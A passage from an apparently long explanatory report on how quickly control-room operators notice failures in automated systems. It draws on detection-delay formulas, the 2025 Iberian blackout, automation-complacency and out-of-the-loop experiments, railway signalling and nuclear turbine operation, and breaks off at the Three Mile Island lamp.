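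An operator who reasons perfectly may therefore dismiss the first call and need two more to change his mind. If he forgets that the alarm system can fail, he will need far more calls. He could avoid the wait by checking whether the alarms still work, for instance by looking up the line on another display or asking the IT staff. An independent watchdog on the alarm system does this check for him, and the rules adopted after 2003 came to require one in some form.

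## How long does it take to notice, and where does the time go?

FirstEnergy's control room took 88 minutes to realise that its alarms had stopped, and Enbridge's staff took more than 17 hours to accept that their pipeline had burst. The detection delay is the time from when a system first departs from its intended behaviour until someone on duty recognises it. This delay is made up of shorter waits with different causes, so a company that wants to reduce it has to find out which wait is longest.

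### From the first deviation to recovery

A deviation usually passes through six stages before staff recognise it:

1. It begins. A valve sticks, say, or a controller starts to follow a bad measurement.
2. It becomes measurable, once the change is larger than the ordinary scatter of the instrument's readings.
3. It reaches the screen, after whatever delay the equipment in between adds.
4. An operator looks at it, either because an alarm or a phone call draws attention to it or because it is next on a routine check.
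5. The operator believes it, and does not put it down to a faulty sensor or to maintenance work.
6. The operator understands it well enough to choose an action.

To prevent harm, the operator must detect the deviation and act on it, and the process must respond, all before the deviation does damage.

Engineers can calculate how long a reading takes to reach the screen, because this depends only on equipment. How soon a deviation becomes measurable depends on how fast it grows. A burst pipe shows up at once, while a slow leak behind a working level controller may stay hidden in the normal scatter of the flow meter readings for weeks. The time operators take to look at a reading, believe it and understand it varies much more. They may also look and dismiss what they see several times.

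### Fifteen minutes at the tank

Suppose the water tank from the first section has an alarm at 85 per cent and no interlock to shut the inlet valve. The level is rising by 1 percentage point a minute, and the tank overflows at 100 per cent. Staff have 15 minutes after the real level passes 85 per cent to notice the rise and prevent an overflow.

| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
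| The filter delays the alarm | 1 | 14 |
| The operator finishes a phone call and acknowledges the alarm | 2 | 12 |
| The operator works out what is wrong | 5 | 7 |
| The inlet valve travels from open to closed | 1 | 6 |

The filter smooths out ripples on the water's surface, but it also delays the level shown on the screen by about a minute. When the tank reaches 85 per cent, the screen still shows 84.

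If the water rises faster, at 2 percentage points a minute, the operator no longer has six minutes to spare. The four steps still take 9 minutes, but the tank overflows 7.5 minutes after the alarm, half a minute before the operator finishes the diagnosis. An engineer would have to set the alarm at 82 per cent or lower to cover this case. If the valve's motor has also failed and a technician needs 20 minutes to drive out and close it by hand, the steps take 28 minutes, so the alarm would have to sound at 72 per cent even at the original speed. A quicker operator would then help very little, because the drive takes most of the time.

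### When no alarm sounds

If the alarm has failed but the display is still correct, the operator can find the rising level only by looking. Suppose the operator looks at the tank every T minutes and notices the problem with probability p at each look. The mean delay is then

T × (1/p − 1/2).

The fault begins at a random moment between two looks, so the first look comes T/2 minutes later on average. The operator needs 1/p looks on average to notice it, and each look after the first adds T minutes. The average total is T/2 + T(1/p − 1), which simplifies to the formula above.

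If an operator checks the display every 10 minutes and has a 0.5 chance of noticing the problem at each check, the mean delay is 15 minutes. If the chance falls to 0.2, perhaps because the display shows the level as one small number among many, the mean delay rises to 45 minutes. Checking twice as often would reduce it to 22.5 minutes, and a clearer display that restored the chance to 0.5 would reduce it to 15 minutes without extra checks.

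Operators can notice a problem too late even when the mean time to notice is well within the time available. Suppose the level starts at 60 and rises by 1 point a minute, so the tank overflows after 40 minutes. Filter, diagnosis and valve take 7 of those minutes, which leaves 33 for noticing. An operator with an even chance of noticing at each look takes 15 minutes on average, less than half the time available, but the tank still overflows in 11 per cent of cases. If the chance is 0.2, it overflows in 48 per cent.

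These figures depend on the assumption that the looks are independent, meaning that an operator who misses the problem at one look is no less likely to catch it at the next. This is usually optimistic. Someone who has decided that the level is rising because of a scheduled refill will probably explain the next reading the same way. Some faults are also harder to see than others. If p is 0.8 for half of all faults and 0.2 for the rest, its average is still 0.5, but the mean delay is 26 minutes instead of 15. If an operator can't notice a fault from the display at all, more looks won't help.

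Irregular looks also lengthen the delay. An operator who looks every 10 minutes on average, but at random moments, has a mean delay of T/p, or 20 minutes if each look has an even chance of catching the fault, because faults are more likely to begin during the long gaps. However, a deviation becomes easier to see as it grows. A level of 85 is harder to overlook than one of 62, which may pass for normal. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two displays or two routines than for predicting the delay in a particular event.

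### Times measured in simulators

*Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981), a report from the Danish laboratory Risø, explains why researchers can record operators' performance more fully in a simulator than in a real plant. In a plant, nobody knows in advance when to start recording or what to record, so investigators must rely on event reports, computer logs and interviews. In a simulator, the experimenter chooses the disturbance beforehand and can prepare to track eye movements, record what operators say as they work and ask them to comment on a replay. However, people in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, so they may well notice it sooner than they would on a real night shift after months of quiet ones.

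Even simulator studies often leave out the first part of the delay. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, simulated the automatic system that holds an offshore platform in place with thrusters. Experienced operators were hard to recruit, so the researchers trained 22 students. Each student watched nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. Midway through a five-minute scenario, up to six readings began to drift, or one froze. At the end a loud alarm sounded, and the student used written rules, which were available throughout, to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". In half the scenarios, an unrelated task kept the student away from the readings for about two minutes before the alarm.

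Students took 14.7 seconds on average to give a correct response when they had watched without a break, and 25.1 seconds after an interruption. Without any aid, they chose correctly in 80 per cent of uninterrupted scenarios and 58 per cent of interrupted ones. Arrows beside the readings that had changed raised accuracy after an interruption to 78 per cent, but saved only about 2.5 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed students what had changed without helping them recall what they had been doing before the interruption.

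Ten extra seconds hardly matter at a tank with 15 minutes to spare, but a wrong answer in two cases out of five could use up all 15 minutes. Timing in this experiment also started at the alarm, so the results show how long the students took to assess the readings and choose a response, not how long they would have taken to notice a failing thruster unprompted.

Nuclear regulators are also short of measurements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges in the preface to *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) that much of the basis for its control-room guidance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and from qualitative operating experience. It set up the test facility to collect data on common control-room tasks. In the volume's two experiments, participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and worked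 through simulated emergency procedures.

Watkins and colleagues compared two levels of automation. In management by consent, the lower level, the automation waits for the operator's approval. In management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator objects. Detection tasks were the most mentally demanding at the lower level. More automation shortened response times in some situations, but not for every type of task. In some scenarios it also increased workload and time pressure, particularly when the task was simple. A company therefore has to measure whether automating more of a procedure saves time on the task in question. Physiological measures, including brain and heart recordings, sometimes showed effects that did not appear in participants' own workload ratings.

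### Time-reliability curves

Nuclear risk analysts need to estimate how often a crew will be too late, and for that an average time is not enough. They use time-reliability curves, which give the probability that a crew has still not diagnosed an event at a given time after the first clear sign of it. In one common version the response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow crews:

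probability of no diagnosis by time t = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ).

Here m is the median time, by which half of all crews have succeeded, and σ describes how much the time varies between crews. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

At the tank, acknowledgement and diagnosis together took 7 minutes. The filter and valve take 2 of the 15 minutes available, which leaves the crew 13. If the median is 7 minutes and σ is 0.6, both invented values, the formula gives about 15 per cent of crews acting too late, although the typical crew has 6 minutes to spare. If the water rises twice as fast, the crew has 5.5 minutes, and about 66 per cent will be too late.

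An analyst who uses such a curve usually makes several assumptions:

- The clock starts at a clear signal, normally an alarm. The curve does not cover the time before it, or a fault that never sets off an alarm.
- The crew has trained for this kind of event and has a procedure for it.
- Time is the main thing that separates success from failure, so a crew with enough of it will almost certainly reach the right diagnosis.

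The third assumption is the weakest. With the invented values, the probability of no diagnosis falls to 0.8 per cent after half an hour and to about 0.02 per cent after an hour. An analyst would need many thousands of simulator runs to check the last figure, so in practice it comes from the assumed shape of the curve. For a delay of 17 hours, as at Enbridge, the formula puts the probability at practically zero. Yet Enbridge's staff had clear alarms and an explanation that satisfied them, and they kept to it as the hours passed. A time-reliability curve suits crews who are still searching for an explanation, but it can badly mislead an analyst about crews who have settled on a wrong one.

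### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies, regulators and regional coordination centres. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's official summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years and attributes it to many interacting factors. It was also the first in which excessive voltage brought the grid down.

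Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines add reactive power, and a surplus raises the voltage. Generators can absorb some of the surplus, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high and disconnect when it is low.

#### The half-hour before

The Spanish control room had noticed trouble half an hour before the collapse, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). The report is by the grid company, Red Eléctrica, which had an interest in how it told the story. At 12:03, power flows and voltages began to oscillate about once every 1.7 seconds, and they continued for almost five minutes. At the worst-affected substations, the voltage swung by up to 30 kilovolts on a network that normally runs at 400.

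Operators followed a protocol for such events. They connected more lines, cut exports to France by 800 megawatts and changed the setting of the direct-current link between the two countries. They also disconnected shunt reactors, because the swings had pulled the average voltage down. The oscillation returned at 12:16, and at 12:19 a slower one appeared, with one swing about every five seconds. Operators cut exports again.

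These measures tended to raise the voltage, since lines that carry less power produce more surplus reactive power. The voltage climbed from 12:22, and operators began to reconnect reactors. They also decided to start another conventional power station in the south, because such plants are supposed to adjust their reactive power automatically as the voltage changes. The gas-fired plant they chose needed an hour and a half to start.

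The control room would have had to order that plant to start at about 11:03 to have it running by 12:33. By 11:03 the voltage had been varying noticeably for half an hour, but no oscillation had yet exceeded 2 per cent of the normal voltage. An operator who recognised the danger at 12:03 would have been too late to use this remedy. Faster remedies may have existed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that other grids often use hydroelectric plants to damp oscillations and that the public reports do not discuss why Spain did not bring any online. Iberdrola and Endesa, power companies that own generating plants in Spain, paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute.

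Operators saw the oscillations without knowing where they came from. The grid company, Red Eléctrica, identified the probable source of the faster one only after the blackout. It traced the oscillation to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz, considered a malfunction in the plant's controls the likely cause, and found traces of the same oscillation from 10:30 onwards. If that is right, an automatic controller may have malfunctioned for about an hour and a half before the effects became large enough to draw attention.

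An ordinary SCADA screen is poorly suited to showing this kind of fault. If it takes a reading every four seconds, it gets less than one reading per swing, and the operator sees a slow wobble that isn't there. Red Eléctrica also had phasor measurement units, which take many synchronised readings a second.

Other information never reached operators' screens. At about 12:22, demand on the transmission grid appeared to rise by about 845 megawatts. Nearly 700 megawatts of that rise came from small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, that had reduced their output or stopped. Red Eléctrica could not observe these generators. According to pv magazine, the expert panel also found that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied.

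The operators' own actions added to the difficulty. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. Software that helps operators judge the state of a grid typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers it. Rapid switching can change the grid before the software has analysed its previous state. According to EPRI, the published reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

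Sources disagree about whether the response to the oscillations worked. Red Eléctrica considered its measures effective every time, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's slides for journalists, also describes them as successful in damping the oscillations. EPRI objected that the measures had treated only symptoms, since the oscillations kept coming back. These views can both be correct, because each oscillation stopped, either through the operators' actions or by itself when the solar plant settled, but the operators had not identified the cause and so could not remove it.

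#### The last 27 seconds

At 12:32 the voltage was still below Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. It rose steadily over the next minute, and then generators began to disconnect. The times and amounts below come from ENTSO-E, except for the time of the final collapse, which comes from Red Eléctrica.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
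| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the continental grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

Every generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power. The voltage rose further, and the protective equipment of other generators disconnected them too.

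The only pause was the 19 seconds after the Granada trip, as the second and third losses came about a second apart. An operator could have seen the loss of 355 megawatts during that pause, but large grids are built to survive losing a single plant. The students on the simulated platform needed almost 15 seconds to choose a button after a loud alarm, with nine readings to consider and the rules to hand. A grid operator would have had to recognise a kind of collapse that had never happened in Europe before, choose a remedy and carry it out.

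Connecting more shunt reactors, the most obvious remedy, was also slow. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators switched the reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E concluded that they could not have connected the rest in time. Power Magazine adds that operators had disconnected some reactors only minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage.

During the collapse, Spain's voltage was too high for too short a time to count as a violation under the rules grid companies use to classify incidents afterwards. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reprints part of the panel's report, records that the voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, whereas a violation requires more than 30. The earlier oscillations did not meet any of the criteria for an incident either. These criteria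 are not alarm limits, but an alarm system that used them would have given the operators no warning of the collapse.

Only automatic equipment could have acted within these seconds, and some did. As the frequency fell, both countries' defence systems disconnected pumps and customers to balance supply and demand. This is the standard response to a power shortage, but disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, which was already too high. EPRI described automatic switching of reactors as effective and noted that Spain had not widely installed it.

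## Why do trained people miss failures of automation that usually works?

Companies automate some tasks because people are too slow to do them, as operators were in the last seconds of the Iberian blackout. They also automate slower tasks because machines are more accurate or cheaper, and then ask a person to check that the machine is working properly. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that this checking could be impossible. Her paper on process plants raised most of the questions that experimenters have studied since.

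### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much of a process as they can. Operators still do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Automation that usually works is hard to monitor because so little happens. Bainbridge concluded from earlier laboratory research that nobody can watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm system has to monitor it. She then asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. When FirstEnergy's alarm system failed in 2003, nobody in the control room noticed for 88 minutes. A traditional remedy for inattention was to make operators log readings at fixed times, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers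 without noticing what they are.

Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. Suppose a program runs a water company's pumps by weighing electricity prices, expected demand and the levels of thirty tanks, and it starts a pump at an odd time. An operator can't redo the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the program because people weren't good enough at scheduling pumps, the operator also has little reason to trust a hunch that the program is wrong.

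Operators need practice to take over a process, and they lose that practice when automation runs it for them. An experienced operator who wants a higher tank level moves the valve once or twice and lets the level settle. Someone who hasn't touched the valve for a year opens it too far, then closes it too far, and the level swings around the target. The operator then can't easily tell whether a fault or clumsy handling is causing the swings, so lost practice can delay the diagnosis as well as the repair.

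Operators who controlled a plant by hand kept an up-to-date mental picture of it. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation must act before building it.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack them. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. The most reliable automation might need the most spending on training, since its operators get the least practice at work.

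She based her conclusions on other people's studies and on what she knew of industrial plants, not on experiments of her own. Psychologists have tested separately whether attention fades, whether reliable automation draws attention away, and whether people who only watch a process understand it less well.

### Attention during a long watch

Bainbridge's half-hour figure rests on laboratory research that Norman Mackworth began for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. The air force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. Mackworth had servicemen watch a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one small step every second, but twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double step. The men had to press a key whenever they saw a double step.

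They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, and 27 and 28 per cent in the last two. Detection fell mostly between the first and second half-hours. Psychologists call this fall during a watch the vigilance decrement and have reproduced it with many other monotonous tasks.

Bainbridge's conclusion that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" goes further than these figures support. Even in their last half-hour, the men in Mackworth's test caught almost three-quarters of the signals. Suppose an operator looks at the tank every 10 minutes, and the operator's chance of noticing a fault at each look falls from 0.84 to 0.72 during a watch, as theirs did. By the formula in the previous section, the mean delay grows from 6.9 minutes to 8.9. Two more minutes may matter if the tank overflows in fifteen, but a decline of this size can't explain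 delays of an hour or more.

The test was also harder than control-room work in some ways and easier in others. A double step was over in an instant, while a wrong tank level stays on the screen and usually gets worse. The men had no phone calls, colleagues or other displays to break the monotony. But they knew a signal would come every few minutes, whereas an operator may wait years for a particular controller to fail. The decrement probably does occur among operators who have to stare at one display, but few control-room jobs consist of that.

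### When steady automation draws attention away

Operators with several tasks must choose what to watch, and they have less reason to watch automation that seems to be working. Researchers call the resulting lack of checking "complacency". Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on it in 1993.

In one experiment, 24 volunteers did a computer task that imitated parts of a pilot's work. They kept a marker on a target with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks and watched a set of engine gauges. An automatic system corrected most of the faults on the gauges, and the volunteers had to correct those it missed. For some volunteers, the system corrected the same share of faults in every ten-minute period, either seven in eight or slightly more than half. For the others, the share switched between these two values every ten minutes.

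Volunteers caught 82 per cent of the faults that their automated system missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when its reliability was constant. It made little difference whether that constant reliability was high or low. The volunteers were able to see the faults, because people in a second experiment who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. The volunteers in the first experiment also had to manage a joystick and fuel tanks, and they stopped looking at the gauges often enough.

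Making automation less steady to keep people alert, as these results might tempt a company to do, could lead operators to distrust it. Bainbridge had warned ten years earlier that operators would stop trusting a computer that someone had made to fail more often. False alarms can cause the same kind of distrust.

The volunteers met many failures in a single session, which would be very unusual in a control room. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore staged only one failure in a half-hour session. Fewer people noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, and people with several tasks did worse than people who only had to watch. Later experiments have found that people often miss the first failure but are better at catching later ones. The average detection rate over many failures in one session therefore probably overstates how well operators would catch the first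 failure in five years.

#### Is it careless to look less often?

*A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) defends operators who check rarely. Closely watching equipment that hardly ever fails may not be worth the effort, because operators have other work to do. They may divide their attention sensibly and still miss the rare failure, and they will then be blamed for it.

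Catching a rare fault can take many hours of monitoring. Suppose the tank's controller fails once in five years, and whoever is on duty looks at the display every 10 minutes, day and night. That makes about 263,000 looks for each failure, or 365 hours at five seconds a look. Looking once an hour reduces this to about 61 hours, but if the operator has an even chance of noticing the fault at each look, the mean delay before noticing it rises from 15 minutes to 90.

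The sensible interval between checks depends on how long the tank takes to overflow. Hourly checks may be enough if that takes most of a night, but they are useless if it takes fifteen minutes. In the second case, the company needs an alarm that doesn't depend on the controller's own sensor. Telling staff to be more careful won't solve the problem, because checking a dozen such tanks would already take up a minute of every ten. The word "complacency" covers both the operator who has worked out a reasonable interval and the one who has stopped checking, and a missed fault alone doesn't show which kind of operator missed it.

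### Watching a process and understanding it

After a period of watching automation, an operator may look at the right display and still be slow to see what is wrong. Researchers call this slower and poorer response the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995.

Students chose routes for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a decision. The researchers compared levels of help ranging from none, through advice the student could accept or reject, to full automation. When the program broke down and the students had to choose for themselves, those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide. They knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others, but understood less well what the facts meant. Students who had kept some part in the decisions lost less of this understanding.

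This agrees with Bainbridge's idea of the running picture. People who make decisions have to work out what each reading means for the next step, whereas people who only watch can see the same readings without doing so. A control room could reduce the effect by leaving some decisions to the operator, but routine work would be slower.

As on the simulated offshore platform, the participants already knew that something had happened when the timing began, so the experiment provides little evidence of how quickly they would notice a silent failure. An inference from the experiment is that poor understanding should also delay noticing, because an operator who doesn't know what the automation is supposed to do can't tell when it does something else.

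### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people practise less, monitor less and understand less as automation does more, more automation should help when it works but do more harm when it fails. Christopher Wickens, an American engineering psychologist, and his colleagues named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a navigation aid for surgeons. A highly automated aid should make the surgeon faster, more accurate and less busy than a simple one would, but its errors should do more harm.

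"DOA" in the title stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more of the work or does later stages of it. A machine that only collects measurements has a lower degree of automation than one that also analyses them, chooses an action and carries it out.

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two others tested the claim in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier experiments. They included an experiment only if it had

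- compared at least two degrees of automation,
- measured performance while the automation worked, and
- measured either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it.

Across eighteen experiments, a higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after the automation failed and poorer situation awareness. According to NASA teaching slides, this trade-off is a general design principle, and transparency, meaning a display that shows what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm.

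#### The shortage of professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, who later proposed the taxonomy in the first section, objected to applying this result to control rooms. They wrote in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the eighteen experiments had used anyone other than students. Two of the four used military personnel, and in at least one of those two, the task was outside the participants' expertise. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

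The results from the four groups did not consistently support the claim. For each group, Jamieson and Skraaning listed a correlation between the degree of automation and performance. A correlation of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every step. For routine performance, the correlation was +1 for the pilots, −0.816 for one military group, and 0 for the other military group and the controllers. Only the controllers had also faced a failure of the automation, and the correlation for their performance during the failure was also 0.

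These zeros are weak evidence, however. The meta-analysis ranked two degrees of automation differently only if the difference was statistically significant, so a small experiment can score 0 even if automation had a real effect. In 2014, nearly all the evidence that more automation makes failures worse came from students, and the evidence from professionals was too weak to contradict it.

#### Licensed crews in a full simulator

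Jamieson and Skraaning next reported the kind of experiment that had been missing. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The crews carried out procedures with a computerised system that guided them through the steps. They used four versions of it, ranging from a manual version to one that did much of the work itself.

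Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack claim predicts. They found no effect on workload or on performance in the failure task. They advised designers to be cautious about extending results from simple work to complex work.

The operators' own ratings, however, showed more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, according to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on this and three related experiments. The statistical evidence for this increase was much stronger than for the rise in situation awareness, which only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.05). The slides label the ratings as support for the lumberjack model.

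Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight, and they had other objections:

- *What failed.* A valve in the plant failed to close, while the procedure system kept working. More help from a system that works should make a valve fault easier to handle, so the experiment did not test what happens when the help itself fails.
- *What counted as situation awareness.* Operators rated how important various plant measurements were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
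- *No routine measure.* The claim compares ordinary work with work after a failure, and the experiment had no measure of ordinary work.
- *Too few crews.* With eight crews in each condition, a real effect could have gone undetected.

The most serious objection, raised again in the dispute over the taxonomy, concerns what failed in the experiment. Even Jamieson and Skraaning do not seem to have settled this at first. Their earlier table lists what appears to be the same experiment, with its performance result under routine work. Both equipment and software failures matter in a control room. A valve that sticks while the software works is common enough, but FirstEnergy's operators lost the software itself, and this experiment can't show how licensed crews would cope with that.

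The objection about situation awareness is also strong, although Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the same questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment.

With so few crews, a study can miss a real effect. Suppose eight crews each work once with little automation and once with a lot. A standard test has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews. If that standard deviation is 60 seconds, more automation could slow the average crew by half a minute and the test would usually miss it. The defence was that a null result is still informative, and that effects outside the laboratory may be too small to matter. A half-minute delay would matter little when a tank is filling slowly, but it would matter when a power grid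 is collapsing.

#### Three other nuclear experiments

The slides describe three more attempts to find the effect, none of them conclusive. In a 2002 experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not measurably change performance after a failure. But the participants worked alone and could ignore the procedure system, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators.

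In 2009, at the Halden research laboratory in Norway, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when equipment failed. None of the operators had worked with automation that ran a whole plant. Researchers searched performance data, videos, simulator logs and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which operators had kept up. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not appeared.

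An experiment from 1998 raised doubts about the idea of a degree of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting by counting how many controllers, interlocks and automatic programs were active in each scenario, and for how long, but they could justify almost any ranking depending on the formula they chose. A plant contains hundreds of automatic devices that switch on and off as the work changes, so a single number for its degree of automation may mean very little.

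### How signallers watch an automatic system

British railway signallers have worked with the same automation, Automatic Route Setting (ARS), for years. ARS uses the timetable to set a route for each train and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers watch it and intervene when needed. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

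Observers sat beside 21 experienced signallers in four signalling centres and recorded what each was doing every five seconds for an hour and a half. On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only watching the screens, with a range from 16 to 73 per cent. They sat back for somewhat more than half of that time. They spent another 22 per cent on activities such as conversation, newspapers and tea, but nobody left the desk for as long as three minutes.

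This pattern looks little like Mackworth's clock test, since the signallers broke up their watching with other activities. The large differences between people on similar workstations suggest that each signaller chose how closely to watch. Trust did not explain the choice, because signallers who watched a lot and those who watched little rated their trust in ARS similarly. The signallers who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions.

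In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson then compared three levels of automation in a training simulator. Six signallers from a large London signal box each worked the same half-hour of the timetable three times. They set every route by hand in one run, used fixed automatic routes in another, and used ARS in the third. Halfway through each run, a researcher announced that a station platform had closed.

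| Average result | By hand | Fixed automatic routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Time spent watching while sitting back, per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 3 min 56 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Score against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |

The routine half of the lumberjack claim holds up here with professional users, since both kinds of automation raised the score and reduced the workload. The gap between 82 and 85 per cent was too small to be reliable, so the simpler automation gave most of the benefit. When the platform closed, workload with ARS roughly doubled but remained lower than with the other two methods. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the signallers then needed extra mental effort to re-engage with the traffic, as the out-of-the-loop problem would predict.

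The experiment provides less evidence about failures. Someone told the signallers about the closure, so they did not have to detect it, and the simulator produced only one score for the whole half-hour. Balfe and colleagues also acknowledge that the study had little statistical power because it had only six participants.

ARS can make poor decisions during disruption because its rules do not cover every circumstance. After the announcement, the signallers placed electronic reminders on parts of the track, which stop ARS from setting routes there, and they used them far more with ARS than in the other two runs. They could do this because they knew in advance where ARS was likely to go wrong. Students who have used a system for an hour do not have this knowledge, which helps experienced staff with familiar weaknesses but not with new kinds of fault. Student experiments may well exaggerate how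 badly experienced staff cope with those familiar weaknesses.

### Why turbine operators avoid full automation

Nuclear turbine operators in Sweden had found their own way of staying in the loop. Andersson watched them through one-way glass during training in a full-scope simulator and interviewed seven of them about the automatic system that starts and stops the turbine. It has three modes. In manual mode, the operator works each pump and valve from a written procedure. In step mode, the system carries out one sequence of actions and waits for the operator to start the next. In automatic mode, it runs through all the sequences and stops only when it has finished or something prevents it from continuing.

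The operators preferred step mode, in which the automation paused between sequences. One described the danger of full automation as sequences that "run away from you". In step mode they read the procedure before each sequence, so they knew what to expect, and afterwards they checked the wall panels to see whether it had happened. If the system stopped with a fault, they also knew roughly where in the procedure it had been. With manual mode, operators mentioned slips and a "tunnel vision" that left little attention for the rest of the plant.

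When the automatic system failed, the operators had to go straight to manual control. They then pieced together what had happened from wall panels, computers and paper diagrams, which could take a long time. The display was little help. It stayed dark while all was well, and if one of the conditions for a sequence lapsed briefly, a light blinked once. The control room's event list did not record the blink, so an operator who saw it and looked for the cause found nothing.

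One operator accidentally shut down the turbine by starting a sequence while one of its conditions was unmet. The panel would have shown this only if he had first pressed a button. On other systems in the control room, operators could leave an alarm unaccepted for a while without consequence. Andersson adds that they used the turbine system so seldom that they had trouble remembering how it differed from the others. Bainbridge had predicted this sort of lapse for automation that rarely needs a person.

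Seven interviews can't establish how often such things happen, but they agree with the ratings from the licensed crews at Halden, who also felt further out of the loop as the procedure system did more. Professionals in both studies thus reported the problem that Endsley and Kiris had found in students, although researchers haven't shown that it makes professionals slower or less accurate when something fails. This may be partly because operators who feel out of the loop try to get back into it. The turbine operators gave up some speed to keep track of the process, and Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless a manager was there to stop them.

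## What should a display show about what the automation is doing?

The Swedish turbine operators avoided full automation partly because its panel stayed dark when nothing was wrong, which gave them little to follow. With a better display, they might have used full automation and still known what it was doing. Accidents at a nuclear plant and an oil depot show the minimum that such a display must do.

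### A lamp and a flat line

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened automatically. The reactor shut down seconds later and the pressure fell, so the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room was lit only while the valve was being signalled to open, so it went out even though the valve was still open. Operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until staff closed another valve on the same pipe, and part of the reactor core melted.

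Other instruments could have shown operators that the lamp was misleading. The pipe behind the valve was hot, but the valve had leaked before the accident and operators blamed the heat on that leak. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were out of sight, on a panel behind the main one. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes (the next section covers such alarm floods). The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind, so an operator who consulted it would have read about conditions that had since changed.

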